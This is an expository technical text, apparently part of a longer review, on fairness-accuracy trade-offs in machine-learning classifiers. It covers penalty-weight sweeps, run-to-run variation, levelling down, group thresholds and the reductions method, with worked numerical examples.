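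The bank also does not need a coin if it can choose from a wide enough range of models. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, consider all classifiers that may use the sensitive attribute, in a population where the probabilities of a positive outcome vary continuously. Every classifier on the trade-off front in this setting minimises error plus λ times the signed gap for some λ. The dent at B therefore arises because the bank was choosing from a short list of deterministic models. When a sweep over a flexible model gives a curve far from the front, the cause is probably something other than the front's shape.

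### Unevenly spaced results

Even on a front with no dents, evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced models. Suppose the front is

error = 0.15 + 0.09 × (1 − gap/0.20)⁴

which also runs from A to C but sags well below the straight line. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the gap from 0.20 to 0.10. The next two steps of the same size reduce it only to 0.08 and 0.06. Half of the curve is empty, and the remaining runs crowd into the other half.

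Wei and Niethammer observed such clumps and spaced their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale instead, but many of the weights still produced nearly identical networks. They describe choosing weights without knowing the shape of the front as an open problem.

The range of weights can be wrong as well as the spacing. Sharma and colleagues prove that for demographic parity, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. With two groups of equal size, the useful range ends at 0.5, so a grid of 0, 1, 2 and so on would skip everything in it except 0. This limit applies when the error and gap are measured on decisions. A surrogate changes the scale, so in practice an engineer has to find the range by trial. A sensible approach is to start with a few widely spaced weights, then add more wherever two neighbouring results are far apart.

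### Training that misses the minimum

A weighted sum defines the best model at each λ, but training may not find it. Runs can end in different local minima as λ changes, as happened with the prejudice remover at large η. Even minimising a surrogate penalty perfectly can leave a wide gap between groups in the model's decisions.

High weights also push models towards a constant prediction, which always removes the penalty. On Adult, once λ exceeds roughly 0.48, a constant prediction has a lower total of error and weighted gap than plain logistic regression. Better models exist at that weight, but to reach them the network must find features that predict income without revealing sex, which is harder than shrinking all the scores towards one value. The fair end of a curve therefore often shows models whose scores have partly shrunk to a constant.

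### Variation between runs

Two runs with the same λ can also give very different gaps. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of classifiers for toxic text, reports that when only the random seed of one language model, DeBERTa-L, was changed, its measure of unequal error rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Depending on the seed, the resulting model was one of the best or one of the worst in the comparison.

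In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by training small networks to predict income from US census data. They did 50 runs in each of three settings, varying the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or both. Varying the order alone produced about as wide a range of gaps as varying both, while varying the initial weights alone produced a far narrower range.

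The gap kept changing from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next, long after accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues trace this to the smaller group, whose predictions are less certain and so change more easily with the latest few updates. The variation persisted with three methods for reducing bias, including a loss term for equalised odds. They also showed that choosing the order of examples in a single epoch could widen or narrow the gap with little effect on accuracy. The measured gap therefore depends partly on when training stops.

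Results may differ less between neighbouring penalty weights than between seeds at the same weight. If λ = 0.3 gives a larger gap than λ = 0.2 in one run each, the order could easily reverse in the next pair of runs.

Averaging over seeds helps, but it can hide a jump. Suppose that at one value of λ, half the runs end at A and half at C. The average is an error of 0.195 and a gap of 0.10, which looks like a good compromise on the plot. But no single run produced that result, and the only way to achieve it would be to choose between the models at random.

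### Choosing the points on test data

Many papers train a large number of models, measure all of them on test data and then plot only the points that no other point dominates. This makes the curve too optimistic, because some of the plotted models scored well on the test data by chance.

Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 0.10. A researcher measures each on its own random sample with 1,000 people per group, where about 30% of people get a positive decision. Chance gives each measured gap a standard deviation of about 0.02. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 0.06 on average, although all the models are equally fair. Testing the models on the same people correlates their sampling errors, which reduces this underestimate but doesn't remove it.

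If a model has a small gap because its random seed produced a lucky order of training examples, the gap may well stay small on new people. But another engineer who uses the same method and λ with a different seed should not expect a gap as small.

### Replacing the sum with a maximum

Wei and Niethammer propose Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of two weighted terms instead of their sum:

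total loss = max{(1 − λ) × scaled error, λ × scaled gap}

Scaling puts both quantities on a range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Without scaling, the quantity with larger numbers would decide the maximum at most weights. In the example, the scaled error and gap are 0 and 1 for A, 0.67 and 0.5 for B, and 1 and 0 for C. At λ = 0.5 the larger weighted values are 0.5 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.5 for C. B has the lowest, so it is selected, as it is for any λ between 0.4 and 0.67. In principle, every point on the front has a weight that selects it, including points in a dent.

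To find the ranges for a network, the team first trains it once on the prediction loss alone and once on the fairness measure alone, and records the smallest and largest values across minibatches.

A maximum depends only on its larger term, which creates ties. A fourth classifier with B's error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.13 would have the same maximum as B at λ = 0.5, even though B dominates it. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) also objects that the method assumes, without justification, that the two objectives add up to a constant. This seems mistaken, because the formula makes only the weights, 1 − λ and λ, add up to a constant. The paper makes a better point when it reports no known fairness work that checks a computed front on a problem where the true front is known.

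Wei and Niethammer tested the method on Adult and on a dataset of criminal defendants. For each dataset, they trained 1,500 networks, using 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data. They measured fairness as the estimated causal effect of the sensitive attribute on the predictions. On Adult with sex as the attribute, 44 of the 1,500 networks were non-dominated on test data, compared with 13 for adversarial training. This is weak evidence that a maximum works better than a sum, because they did not train a weighted sum with the same fairness measure, and having more non-dominated points does not make the points better. They also selected the points on test data, and each split had its own test set, so networks with favourable test sets were more likely to count as non-dominated. The method still produced many dominated networks, which they attribute mainly to imperfect optimisation.

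### Setting a limit on the gap

Another option is to choose a limit on the gap and minimise the error among models that meet it. Any limit from 0.10 up to just below 0.20 selects B. The limit also has a plain meaning, which λ lacks.

Enforcing the limit is difficult. Common algorithms multiply the gap by a weight that acts like λ but changes during training, rising while the gap is above the limit and falling otherwise. With the three classifiers and a limit of 0.10, this multiplier would settle around 0.45 and the model would switch back and forth between A and C. Choosing at random among the models from different stages of training then gives the lottery between A and C, which is better than B.

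### Following several gradients at once

Multi-gradient methods do not use fixed weights. The algorithm of Padh and colleagues, which they combine with their hyperbolic-tangent surrogate, computes one gradient for the prediction loss and one for each fairness term. It then searches for the shortest weighted average of these gradients. If that vector is not zero, a small step in the opposite direction reduces every objective.

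A model with two parameters might have a prediction loss with gradient (1, 0) and a penalty with gradient (−0.6, 0.8). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.2, 0.4), which weights them equally. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both objectives at the same rate. With a penalty weight of λ = 3, the weighted sum has gradient (−0.8, 2.4), and a small step against this gradient lowers the penalty but raises the prediction loss.

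If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every objective, and the algorithm stops at a Pareto stationary point. When the objectives are smooth, every point on the front is Pareto stationary, but so are other points, including some poor local solutions. The scale of the objectives also affects the direction, so Padh and colleagues divide each gradient by the initial value of its loss. Drawing a curve with the basic method is harder because each run ends at a single compromise and the user cannot directly choose which one.

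### One network for all weights

A sweep normally requires training a new model for every λ. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, instead train one network that takes λ as an extra input. Some of its layers scale and shift the network's internal features according to λ. During training, the algorithm draws λ at random and minimises the ordinary penalised loss for that value, so the network learns to adapt to λ. The user can then trace the curve by changing λ in the trained network. In theory, a large enough network does as well at each λ as one trained for that λ alone.

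The team also wanted to know how much of a curve is noise. In one test, they evaluated the same model on two random draws of COMPAS test data, and one curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66.

They therefore use a separate calibration set to put a range around the front. One of their methods, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a 95% interval for accuracy of plus or minus

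√(ln(40) / 2n)

where n is the number of people in the calibration set. That is 0.061 for 500 people and 0.006 for 50,000. Their other intervals make more use of the data. The upper end of the range for the smallest achievable gap is safe even if the network is poor, because any model with a known accuracy and gap proves that such a pair is achievable. The lower end is safe only if the network is close to the best possible. To check this, the team trains two ordinary models at random weights and lowers the range if either does better. This changed 2 of the 12 ranges they plotted.

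They then counted how many models from other methods fell clearly short of the range, across Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and a set of online comments:

| Method | Share clearly short of the front |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid surrogate | 33% |
| Penalty with a linear surrogate | 14% |
| Penalty with density estimates of approval rates | 3% |
| Separate networks, one for each λ | 2% |

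The four non-adversarial methods all minimise a weighted sum of prediction loss and penalty, so the straight-line geometry they share cannot explain a difference between 33% and 2%. The choice of surrogate and its effect on training probably matter much more. The low figure for separate networks needs some caution, because Taufiq and colleagues built the range from a network trained on the same kind of loss, and the comparison would not reveal a weakness common to both. But hardly any model from any method did better than the range allowed, so there is no sign of a large weakness.

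Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, cover all the weights in another way. They keep two complete sets of network weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and use

θ = (1 − α) × ω₁ + α × ω₂

where α runs from 0 to 1. Each training batch draws a random α, builds the network θ and minimises prediction loss + α × penalty. An extra term keeps the two sets from becoming too similar. After training, every α gives a different model on the line between them. The method needs twice the memory of an ordinary network.

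On four census datasets and CelebA, the resulting curves mostly matched those of 20 separately trained networks, and on CelebA they were noticeably smoother. Extending the range did not help, as multiplying the penalty by 5 raised the error above the highest in the original range.

The curve's smoothness, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of stability, may only reflect the method. All the points come from one training run, so an unlucky order of examples would shift the whole curve instead of making it jagged. The same applies to a network that receives λ as an input. Measuring the stability of either curve requires repeated training with new seeds.

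### Estimating the best achievable front

Comparing methods with one another cannot show whether all of them are far from the optimum. Recent work tries to estimate the front itself.

Wilms and Heitz applied their result on group-specific thresholds to the Adult dataset. They fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 records without sex as a feature, then tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds, one for men and one for women, on 40,222 test records. The best pairs dominated the trade-off curve that Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method had produced from the same training data.

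The thresholds had an advantage because they could differ by sex, which the multi-gradient method did not use for its decisions. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the multi-gradient model was less accurate even at the most accurate end of the curve, where the best rule uses a threshold of 0.5 for both groups and knowing a person's sex doesn't help. When Wilms and Heitz sorted people by the logistic regression's probabilities, the multi-gradient model's decisions changed gradually around the threshold. This is weaker evidence than the lower accuracy, because some gradual change is unavoidable when people are sorted by the probabilities of a model that ranks them differently.

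Choosing the best threshold pairs on the test set made the result look better than it should, though with 40,000 records probably by only a few thousandths. The approach assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that group-specific rules are allowed. It also handles only one fairness score at a time, so it can't handle equalised odds.

Locating the front takes less information than building a model that reaches it. Wilms and Heitz point out that the distribution of success probabilities within each group is enough to locate it. Sharma and colleagues turn a similar idea into an estimator that needs only each person's group and *soft label*, the probability of a positive outcome.

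A small example with invented soft labels shows how it works:

| | Soft labels | Approved at λ = 0 | Approved at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Group B | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Expected error | | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gap | | 0.50 | 0 |

For demographic parity with groups of equal size, the best thresholds are 0.5 + λ for the favoured group and 0.5 − λ for the other, or 0.65 and 0.35 at λ = 0.15. Approving a person with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the expected number of errors, and refusing them adds 0.7. Closing the gap therefore raises the error rate by at least five percentage points here, and the calculation uses no features or trained classifier. To trace the whole curve, the algorithm searches for values of λ by bisection.

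Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known probabilities, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult dataset. Their curve lay below those of several fairness methods, including the fairret penalties. The exception was MIFPO, whose curve for demographic parity was usually lower still. The team says MIFPO computes a different bound, one that possibly no classifier can reach.

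The estimator assumes that the soft labels are the true probabilities. For Adult they came from a logistic regression, and an overconfident model would make the front look better than it is. If 80% of a group of applicants repay but the model gives them all a soft label of 0.95, the error rate from approving them appears to be 5% instead of 20%. The method also assumes that classifiers may use the sensitive attribute, so an attribute-blind model may be unable to reach the front even with unlimited data. The statistical guarantees apply at a fixed λ. They extend to a grid of weights chosen in advance, but not yet to the bisection search, which chooses each λ based on the data.

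In some US discrimination cases, the person who sues must show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory model that performed comparably. Most claimants can't train a rival to a large commercial model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a formula that bounds the lowest achievable loss at each demographic parity gap. It fits the formula to as few as seven small models and extrapolates to the size of the disputed one. The formula assumes that a particular process generates the data and that the best models have a kind of symmetry. It still worked in simulations that broke these assumptions, but the tests used only synthetic data.

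### How to report a curve

To get a trustworthy curve, the engineer trains on one set of data, uses a separate validation set to choose the penalty weights, stopping point and any other settings, and measures the chosen models once on a separate test set. The plot should show all the chosen models, including any that looked efficient in validation but are dominated on the test set, because removing those would bring back the selection problem.

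Each λ needs several seeds, and the plot should show both the individual runs and their average, so that a jump between two kinds of model stays visible. Error bars belong on both axes. It helps to distinguish variation between seeds, which more training runs can measure, from uncertainty about a fixed model, which depends on the number of test records in each group. For models that take too much compute to retrain, Ganesh and colleagues suggest using variation between late epochs of one run as a rough substitute for variation between runs.

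The share of people who receive a positive prediction should be reported alongside the error and the fairness gap, because a sharp rise or fall in that share can be a sign that the model is drifting towards giving everyone the same prediction.

Every plot should also include a lottery as a baseline. The simplest one mixes the unpenalised model with a constant prediction, and a stronger one mixes it with the best fair model available. The published Adult results for the prejudice remover show how much this adds. Both lotteries below start from plain logistic regression and match the prejudice remover's gap:

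| Penalty weight | Gap | Error, prejudice remover | Error, lottery with constant prediction | Error, lottery with two-naive-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 5 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| η = 15 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.177 |
| η = 30 | 0.010 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.185 |

The penalty beats the simple lottery by more than a percentage point at η = 5 and η = 15, but by almost nothing at η = 30. It matches the stronger lottery at η = 5 and does worse at η = 15 and η = 30. An engineer willing to randomise would therefore have little use for the prejudice remover on this dataset. The table is still useful to engineers who won't randomise, because it shows how much error the deterministic rule adds.

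## Who gains and who loses when the gap closes?

A gap between two groups can shrink because the worse-off group does better, because the better-off group does worse, or both. A penalty on the difference treats all of these alike. Take an invented screening model that misses 10% of cancers in group A and 30% in group B, with 100 cancer patients in each group:

| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap | Total missed |
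|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 40 |
| Helps group B | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Meets in the middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Harms group A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 60 |
| Harms both groups | 40% | 40% | 0 | 80 |

The last four models all have a penalty of zero, so they differ only in prediction loss. That loss counts false alarms as well as missed cancers, so training won't necessarily choose the model that misses the fewest cancers. Philosophers call it *levelling down* when a gap closes because the better-off lose and nobody gains.

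### Why training usually moves both groups

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results from enforcing equality while maximising accuracy. Changing the decisions a model is least sure of reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups contain such decisions. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing some of these decisions in each group.

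The eight loan applicants used to estimate the best achievable front are an example of this. The four in group A have repayment chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the four in group B have chances of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Meet in the middle | 2 | 2 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Help B only | 3 | 3 | 0.325 | 0 |
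| Harm A only | 1 | 1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Help B halfway | 3 | 2 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

Among the policies with no gap, meeting in the middle has the lowest error. But the last policy has an even lower error, and group B does exactly as well under it. Refusing the third applicant in group A closes the gap without helping group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor under each group's rate instead of limiting the difference between groups. They enforced the floor on the Adult dataset with a separate threshold for each sex. As the floor rose, the women's rate of positive predictions climbed until it met the men's, and then both rose together. Ordinary demographic parity lowered the men's rate instead. Raising the floor until the two rates met reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, but raising it only to the women's rate under ordinary parity reduced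 accuracy less. These results come from the training data.

Anyone who sets a minimum must still choose the right quantity to apply it to. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what ought to be above the minimum, just as egalitarianism does not specify what ought to be equal. A higher approval rate, for instance, may not benefit a group if the extra borrowers default.

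### Image classifiers that got worse for everybody

In the loan example, at least group B gains. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found a worse pattern in large image networks in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). They trained classifiers for 13 attributes on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and compared normally trained networks with the same networks trained using fairness penalties, oversampling, adversarial training and several other methods. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both groups. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, which equality of opportunity is meant to equalise. When the team increased the weight of a fairness penalty, the gap in true positive rates narrowed, but accuracy fell for the worst-served group.

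A large network can fit its training data so well that a penalty has nothing left to correct. Even then, anything that makes the network worse in general can narrow the gap on new images. Suppose a network is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B. Replacing a fifth of its yes-or-no predictions with coin tosses lowers its accuracy to 82% and 74%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 8. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may work in a similar way, by adding noise to the gradients, but they did not test this.

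Their own method generates extra training images by blending existing ones, and adds them for whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. The results show how badly the gap can track the welfare of the worst-served group:

| | Worst-group accuracy | True positive gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 images: ordinary training | 85.7% | 23.2 points | 89.4% |
| Two groups, 10,000 images: added images | 85.9% | 25.0 points | 89.6% |
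| Four groups, 160,000 images: ordinary training | 61.7% | 22.0 points | 87.4% |
| Four groups, 160,000 images: added images | 68.1% | 12.3 points | 85.8% |

The four groups are the combinations of sex and true label. With two groups, accuracy rose slightly for both sexes, or at least for the worse-served one, yet the gap widened. The team therefore recommends reporting the error of the worst-served group. That group's true positive rate alone is not enough, because a classifier that labels everyone positive achieves a perfect rate.

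### The front between two groups' losses

The trade-off curves discussed so far plot error against gap, but we can also plot group A's loss against group B's. A model is on this *group-loss front* if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising the other's. A model can be on the error-gap front but not on the group-loss front.

Take an invented model with one adjustable number θ and two groups of equal size:

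loss A = 0.1 + θ²

loss B = 0.3 + (θ − 0.4)²

Training with λ times the absolute difference between the two losses gives:

| λ | θ | Loss A | Loss B | Gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.340 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.260 | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| 0.625 or more | 0.45 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0 | 0.303 |

As λ rises to 0.5, group A's loss increases and group B's decreases. Above 0.5, raising λ further increases both groups' losses. The final model is on the Pareto front for average loss and gap, because no other value of θ closes the gap, but it is not on the Pareto front for the two groups' losses, because both would be lower at θ = 0.4.

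While group B has the higher loss, the total can be written as

(0.5 − λ) × loss A + (0.5 + λ) × loss B

Once λ exceeds 0.5, group A's weight is negative, and training lowers the total by worsening predictions for group A. This happens here because group B has the higher loss even at θ = 0.4, its best value. If the two losses had been equal somewhere between the groups' best models, the gap would have closed before λ reached 0.5, and the path would have stayed on the front.

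A penalty that depends on something other than the group losses can push a model off the Pareto front of those losses at a much lower weight. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel plotted a path of models trained with an individual-fairness penalty, which grows when people with similar outcomes but from different groups get different scores. That path also left the group-loss front.

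Their alternative, BADR, keeps the fairness measure out of the model's own loss. It works on two levels:

- The lower level trains the model on a weighted sum of the group losses.
- The upper level adjusts the group weights to make the chosen fairness measure as small as possible.

The weights cannot be negative, so with suitable losses every candidate model is on the group-loss front. For large datasets, the algorithm updates the model and the weights together instead of retraining the model for each set of weights. In the example above, BADR would stop at θ = 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.04. With two groups, it can adjust only one number, so the smallest gap it can reach may be large.

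On 102 datasets drawn from US census surveys, BADR had an average test accuracy of 0.763 and an individual-unfairness score of 0.295. Giving both groups equal weight produced an accuracy of 0.764 and an unfairness score of 0.343. Tanji and colleagues compared BADR only with other ways of weighting groups, so these figures do not show that it beats a penalty. The guarantee also requires strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

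### What limited data adds

A designer who picks a point on the front still has to estimate the model from a sample. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this problem for a linear model that serves two groups, and find that estimation can add much more error for one group than for the other.

In the example with θ, suppose the designer gives group A a weight of 0.25 and group B a weight of 0.75. The weighted loss is lowest at θ = 0.30. If sampling error leads to θ = 0.34, the weighted loss rises by less than 0.002. But group A's loss rises by 0.026 while group B's falls by 0.006, so the model favours group B more than the designer intended.

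If the designer knows how features are distributed in each group, as when a lender has every applicant's file but few repayment records, the designer should collect more outcomes from groups that have more weight in the objective and whose features vary more. If the designer must also estimate those distributions, and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, sampling the groups more evenly is better. Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the entire front at once. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

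### When is levelling down acceptable?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is rarely justified. If a screening system misses more cancers in Black patients, lowering its detection rate for white patients makes the rates equal without saving anyone. They object that this harms people arbitrarily, can express contempt for the group it was meant to help, and distracts from real remedies such as better data or wider access to care. They compare it to Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971, although Black residents gained nothing from the closure except that white residents were excluded too.

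Only a strict egalitarian, who values only equality, would consider such an outcome an overall improvement. Most egalitarians also care about welfare. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, see no benefit in it.

The argument is weaker when the benefit is scarce. If a college has 100 places, an extra place for group B means one fewer for group A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from those that a fairness method adds by changing the overall rate of positive decisions.

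Parity can matter in itself when a good is *positional*, meaning its value to one person depends on how much others have, as with a place near the front of a queue. An abstract in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) argues that levelling down such goods can improve some people's absolute position, and that fair competition may also justify levelling down. *Priority and Position* explains that a prioritarian can accept this argument without valuing equality, because the worse off gain only if the better off lose.

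Mittelstadt and colleagues accept an exception for scarce resources but doubt that it covers most classifiers, which have no fixed number of positive decisions. A developer who relies on scarcity should therefore set that number in advance. Whether the exception applies can depend on how a system is used. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another, but a hospital may have a limited number of follow-up scans.

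*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that combines equality with a minimum for each group, so that the better-off group doesn't fall below its baseline.

### Reordering people within a group

Group averages can also hide changes among a group's members. An attribute-blind model cannot treat women differently from men directly, so it has to rely on features correlated with being a woman. For example, under the rule of Song and colleagues, with λ = 0.2 and men as the favoured group, the model can reject a woman with a success probability of 0.55 because her other features resemble a man's, and accept a woman with a probability of 0.45 because her features do not.

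Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley demonstrate this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* with 2,000 artificial job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The team trained an attribute-blind model with Zafar and colleagues' covariance method. The hiring rates became nearly equal, but the model now rewarded long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to qualify before. (The published recipe for the data gives longer hair to the more experienced group, contrary to the paper's description, so anyone repeating the experiment should swap the two.)

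They saw the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The method turned 43 acceptances in the test data into rejections, including those of 5 women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method favoured fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. It would therefore disadvantage women who entered the male-dominated fields.

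Group thresholds avoid the reordering, because a stronger woman never loses to a weaker one. Like Wilms and Heitz, Lipton and colleagues prove that such thresholds are the best choice when the probabilities are known. In practice the probabilities are estimates, but the advantage was still large on most public datasets. The table gives the protected group's positive rate as a percentage of the other group's:

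| Dataset | No fairness method | Covariance method | Group thresholds at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

"The same accuracy" means the covariance method's accuracy, which was 0.74 on the credit data. The model without a fairness method had an accuracy of 0.82 on the same data.

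### Why developers may still avoid group thresholds

A threshold that depends on sex or race openly uses that attribute to make decisions about individuals. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment decisions based explicitly on protected characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does the same for lending, and according to Fallah and colleagues, lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. A model trained with a fairness penalty avoids this open use if it doesn't take the attribute as an input.

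Leaving sex out of a model's inputs may offer less legal protection than it appears to, because Title VII also covers intentional discrimination through proxies. If the other features completely reveal a person's sex, a flexible model that isn't given sex can reproduce any rule that uses it directly. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly. They also note that the legal status of openly treating groups differently is debated.

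### Parity by sex, disparity by age

Closing a gap on one attribute can open a gap on another, an effect known as *fairness gerrymandering*. The error rates below are invented, and the four subgroups are the same size:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 10% | 10% |
| Older men | 10% | 20% |
| Younger women | 20% | 10% |
| Older women | 20% | 20% |

Before the penalty is added, the average error is 10% for men and 20% for women, and 15% in both age groups. Afterwards it is 15% for both sexes, but 10% for younger people and 20% for older people. The penalty on the gap between the sexes falls to zero, and no term in the loss measures the new gap between the age groups.

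Cherepanova and colleagues report this effect in their chest X-ray study. The equal-loss penalty narrowed the gap between the sexes most for consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. AUC on the test images fell from 0.896 to 0.835 for men and rose from 0.808 to 0.819 for women, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model performed worse on men. The differences between age groups also grew, though with only 234 test images to divide by age, chance could account for much of that increase.

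The team's explanation is that images with a shared trait, such as age or skin tone, lie close together in the network's internal features, so moving the decision boundary to help one group can change the predictions for a whole cluster of similar people. Their face-recognition experiment, which separated women's faces by a wider margin, gives this some support. Dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the validation photographs that went from right to wrong under the new model, but only 3.8% of those that went from wrong to right. On a separate collection with race labels, accuracy fell for all four racial groups, and it fell most, by 4.6 points, for Asian people, on whom the original model had already performed worst.

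## How do penalties compare with constraints and corrections after training?

The main alternatives to a fairness penalty are constrained methods and corrections after training (post-processing). Constrained methods search for the penalty weights needed to keep the gap within a limit, and the best-known one has a guarantee that fixed-weight penalties lack. Post-processing can match some penalties with a fraction of the computation. Penalties still have advantages when the engineer wants a single deterministic model that does not need to know or guess anyone's group.

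### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. A standard algorithm, such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees, solves each problem without taking the fairness criterion as an input.

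The method works as a game between two players. A learner chooses a classifier, and an opponent chooses a *constraint weight* for each fairness requirement, for example that group A's approval rate may exceed the overall rate by at most 0.05. The learner wants a low total of error plus weighted violations, and the opponent wants a high one. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total at the current weights.
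2. The algorithm measures how far that classifier's decisions break each requirement.
3. It raises the weights on broken requirements and lowers the others, keeping the sum of the weights below a cap B.

The output is the collection of classifiers from all the rounds. To decide about an applicant, the bank draws one of them at random.

For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the weights add a fixed amount to the training loss for approving anyone in the favoured group and subtract the same amount for approving anyone in the other. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and the fixed amount is 0.2. If an applicant in the favoured group repays with probability p, approval has an expected loss of 1 − p + 0.2 and refusal has an expected loss of p, so approval has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 0.6. In the other group, the threshold is 0.4. A classifier that receives S can apply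 these two thresholds directly, while an attribute-blind one has to approximate them from the other features.

The eight loan applicants from earlier sections show how the game settles. The borderline cases are the person in group A with a 0.6 chance of repaying and the person in group B with a 0.4 chance. With a surcharge below 0.2, the best classifier approves three people in A and one in B, with an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.50. With a surcharge above 0.2, it approves two in each group, with an error of 0.30 and no gap. If the limit on the gap is 0.25, the surcharge rises when the first classifier is in use and falls when the second is, so it hovers around 0.2. The final lottery uses each classifier half the time, which gives an error of 0.275 and a gap of 0.25.

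At the weights where the game settles, every classifier in the lottery minimises the same weighted sum, so a fixed penalty on the signed gap in decisions could have produced any of them. The game adds an automatic search for the weight and a way to mix the resulting classifiers.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a deterministic version that resembles an ordinary penalty sweep. It trains one classifier at each point on a grid of weights, and the user picks one. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider too much computation. The grid version performed about as well as the game-based version on test data, although it sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data.

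### What the guarantee covers

Let ν be the most that either player could still gain by changing its choice when the game stops. The guarantee, which holds with high probability, has two parts:

error ≤ lowest error of any lottery that meets the limits + 2ν + sampling error

violation ≤ limit + (1 + 2ν)/B + sampling error

The sampling error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. For the violation, it depends on the number of records in each group, so the guarantee is weaker when a group is small.

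A penalty with a fixed λ sets no limit on the disparity between groups. The surrogate it penalises can be zero while decisions remain unequal, and training may end in a local minimum. The reductions method measures the decisions themselves and can use models without gradients, such as decision trees.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. It assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round, but logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead, and nobody can minimise the error of a large network exactly. It may also take a very long time to reach. For demographic parity with two groups, the theorem promises that the game will stop within

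16 × B² × ln(5) / ν²

rounds. With B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the violation can still exceed the limit by 0.11, and the bound is about a million rounds. The algorithm checks ν as it goes and may stop much sooner. But the AIF360 version runs for only 50 rounds by default, according to Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*.

The guarantee also applies only to the randomised mixture of classifiers as a whole, not to any single classifier in it. The method cannot enforce equal precision, because that criterion conditions on the model's own predictions.

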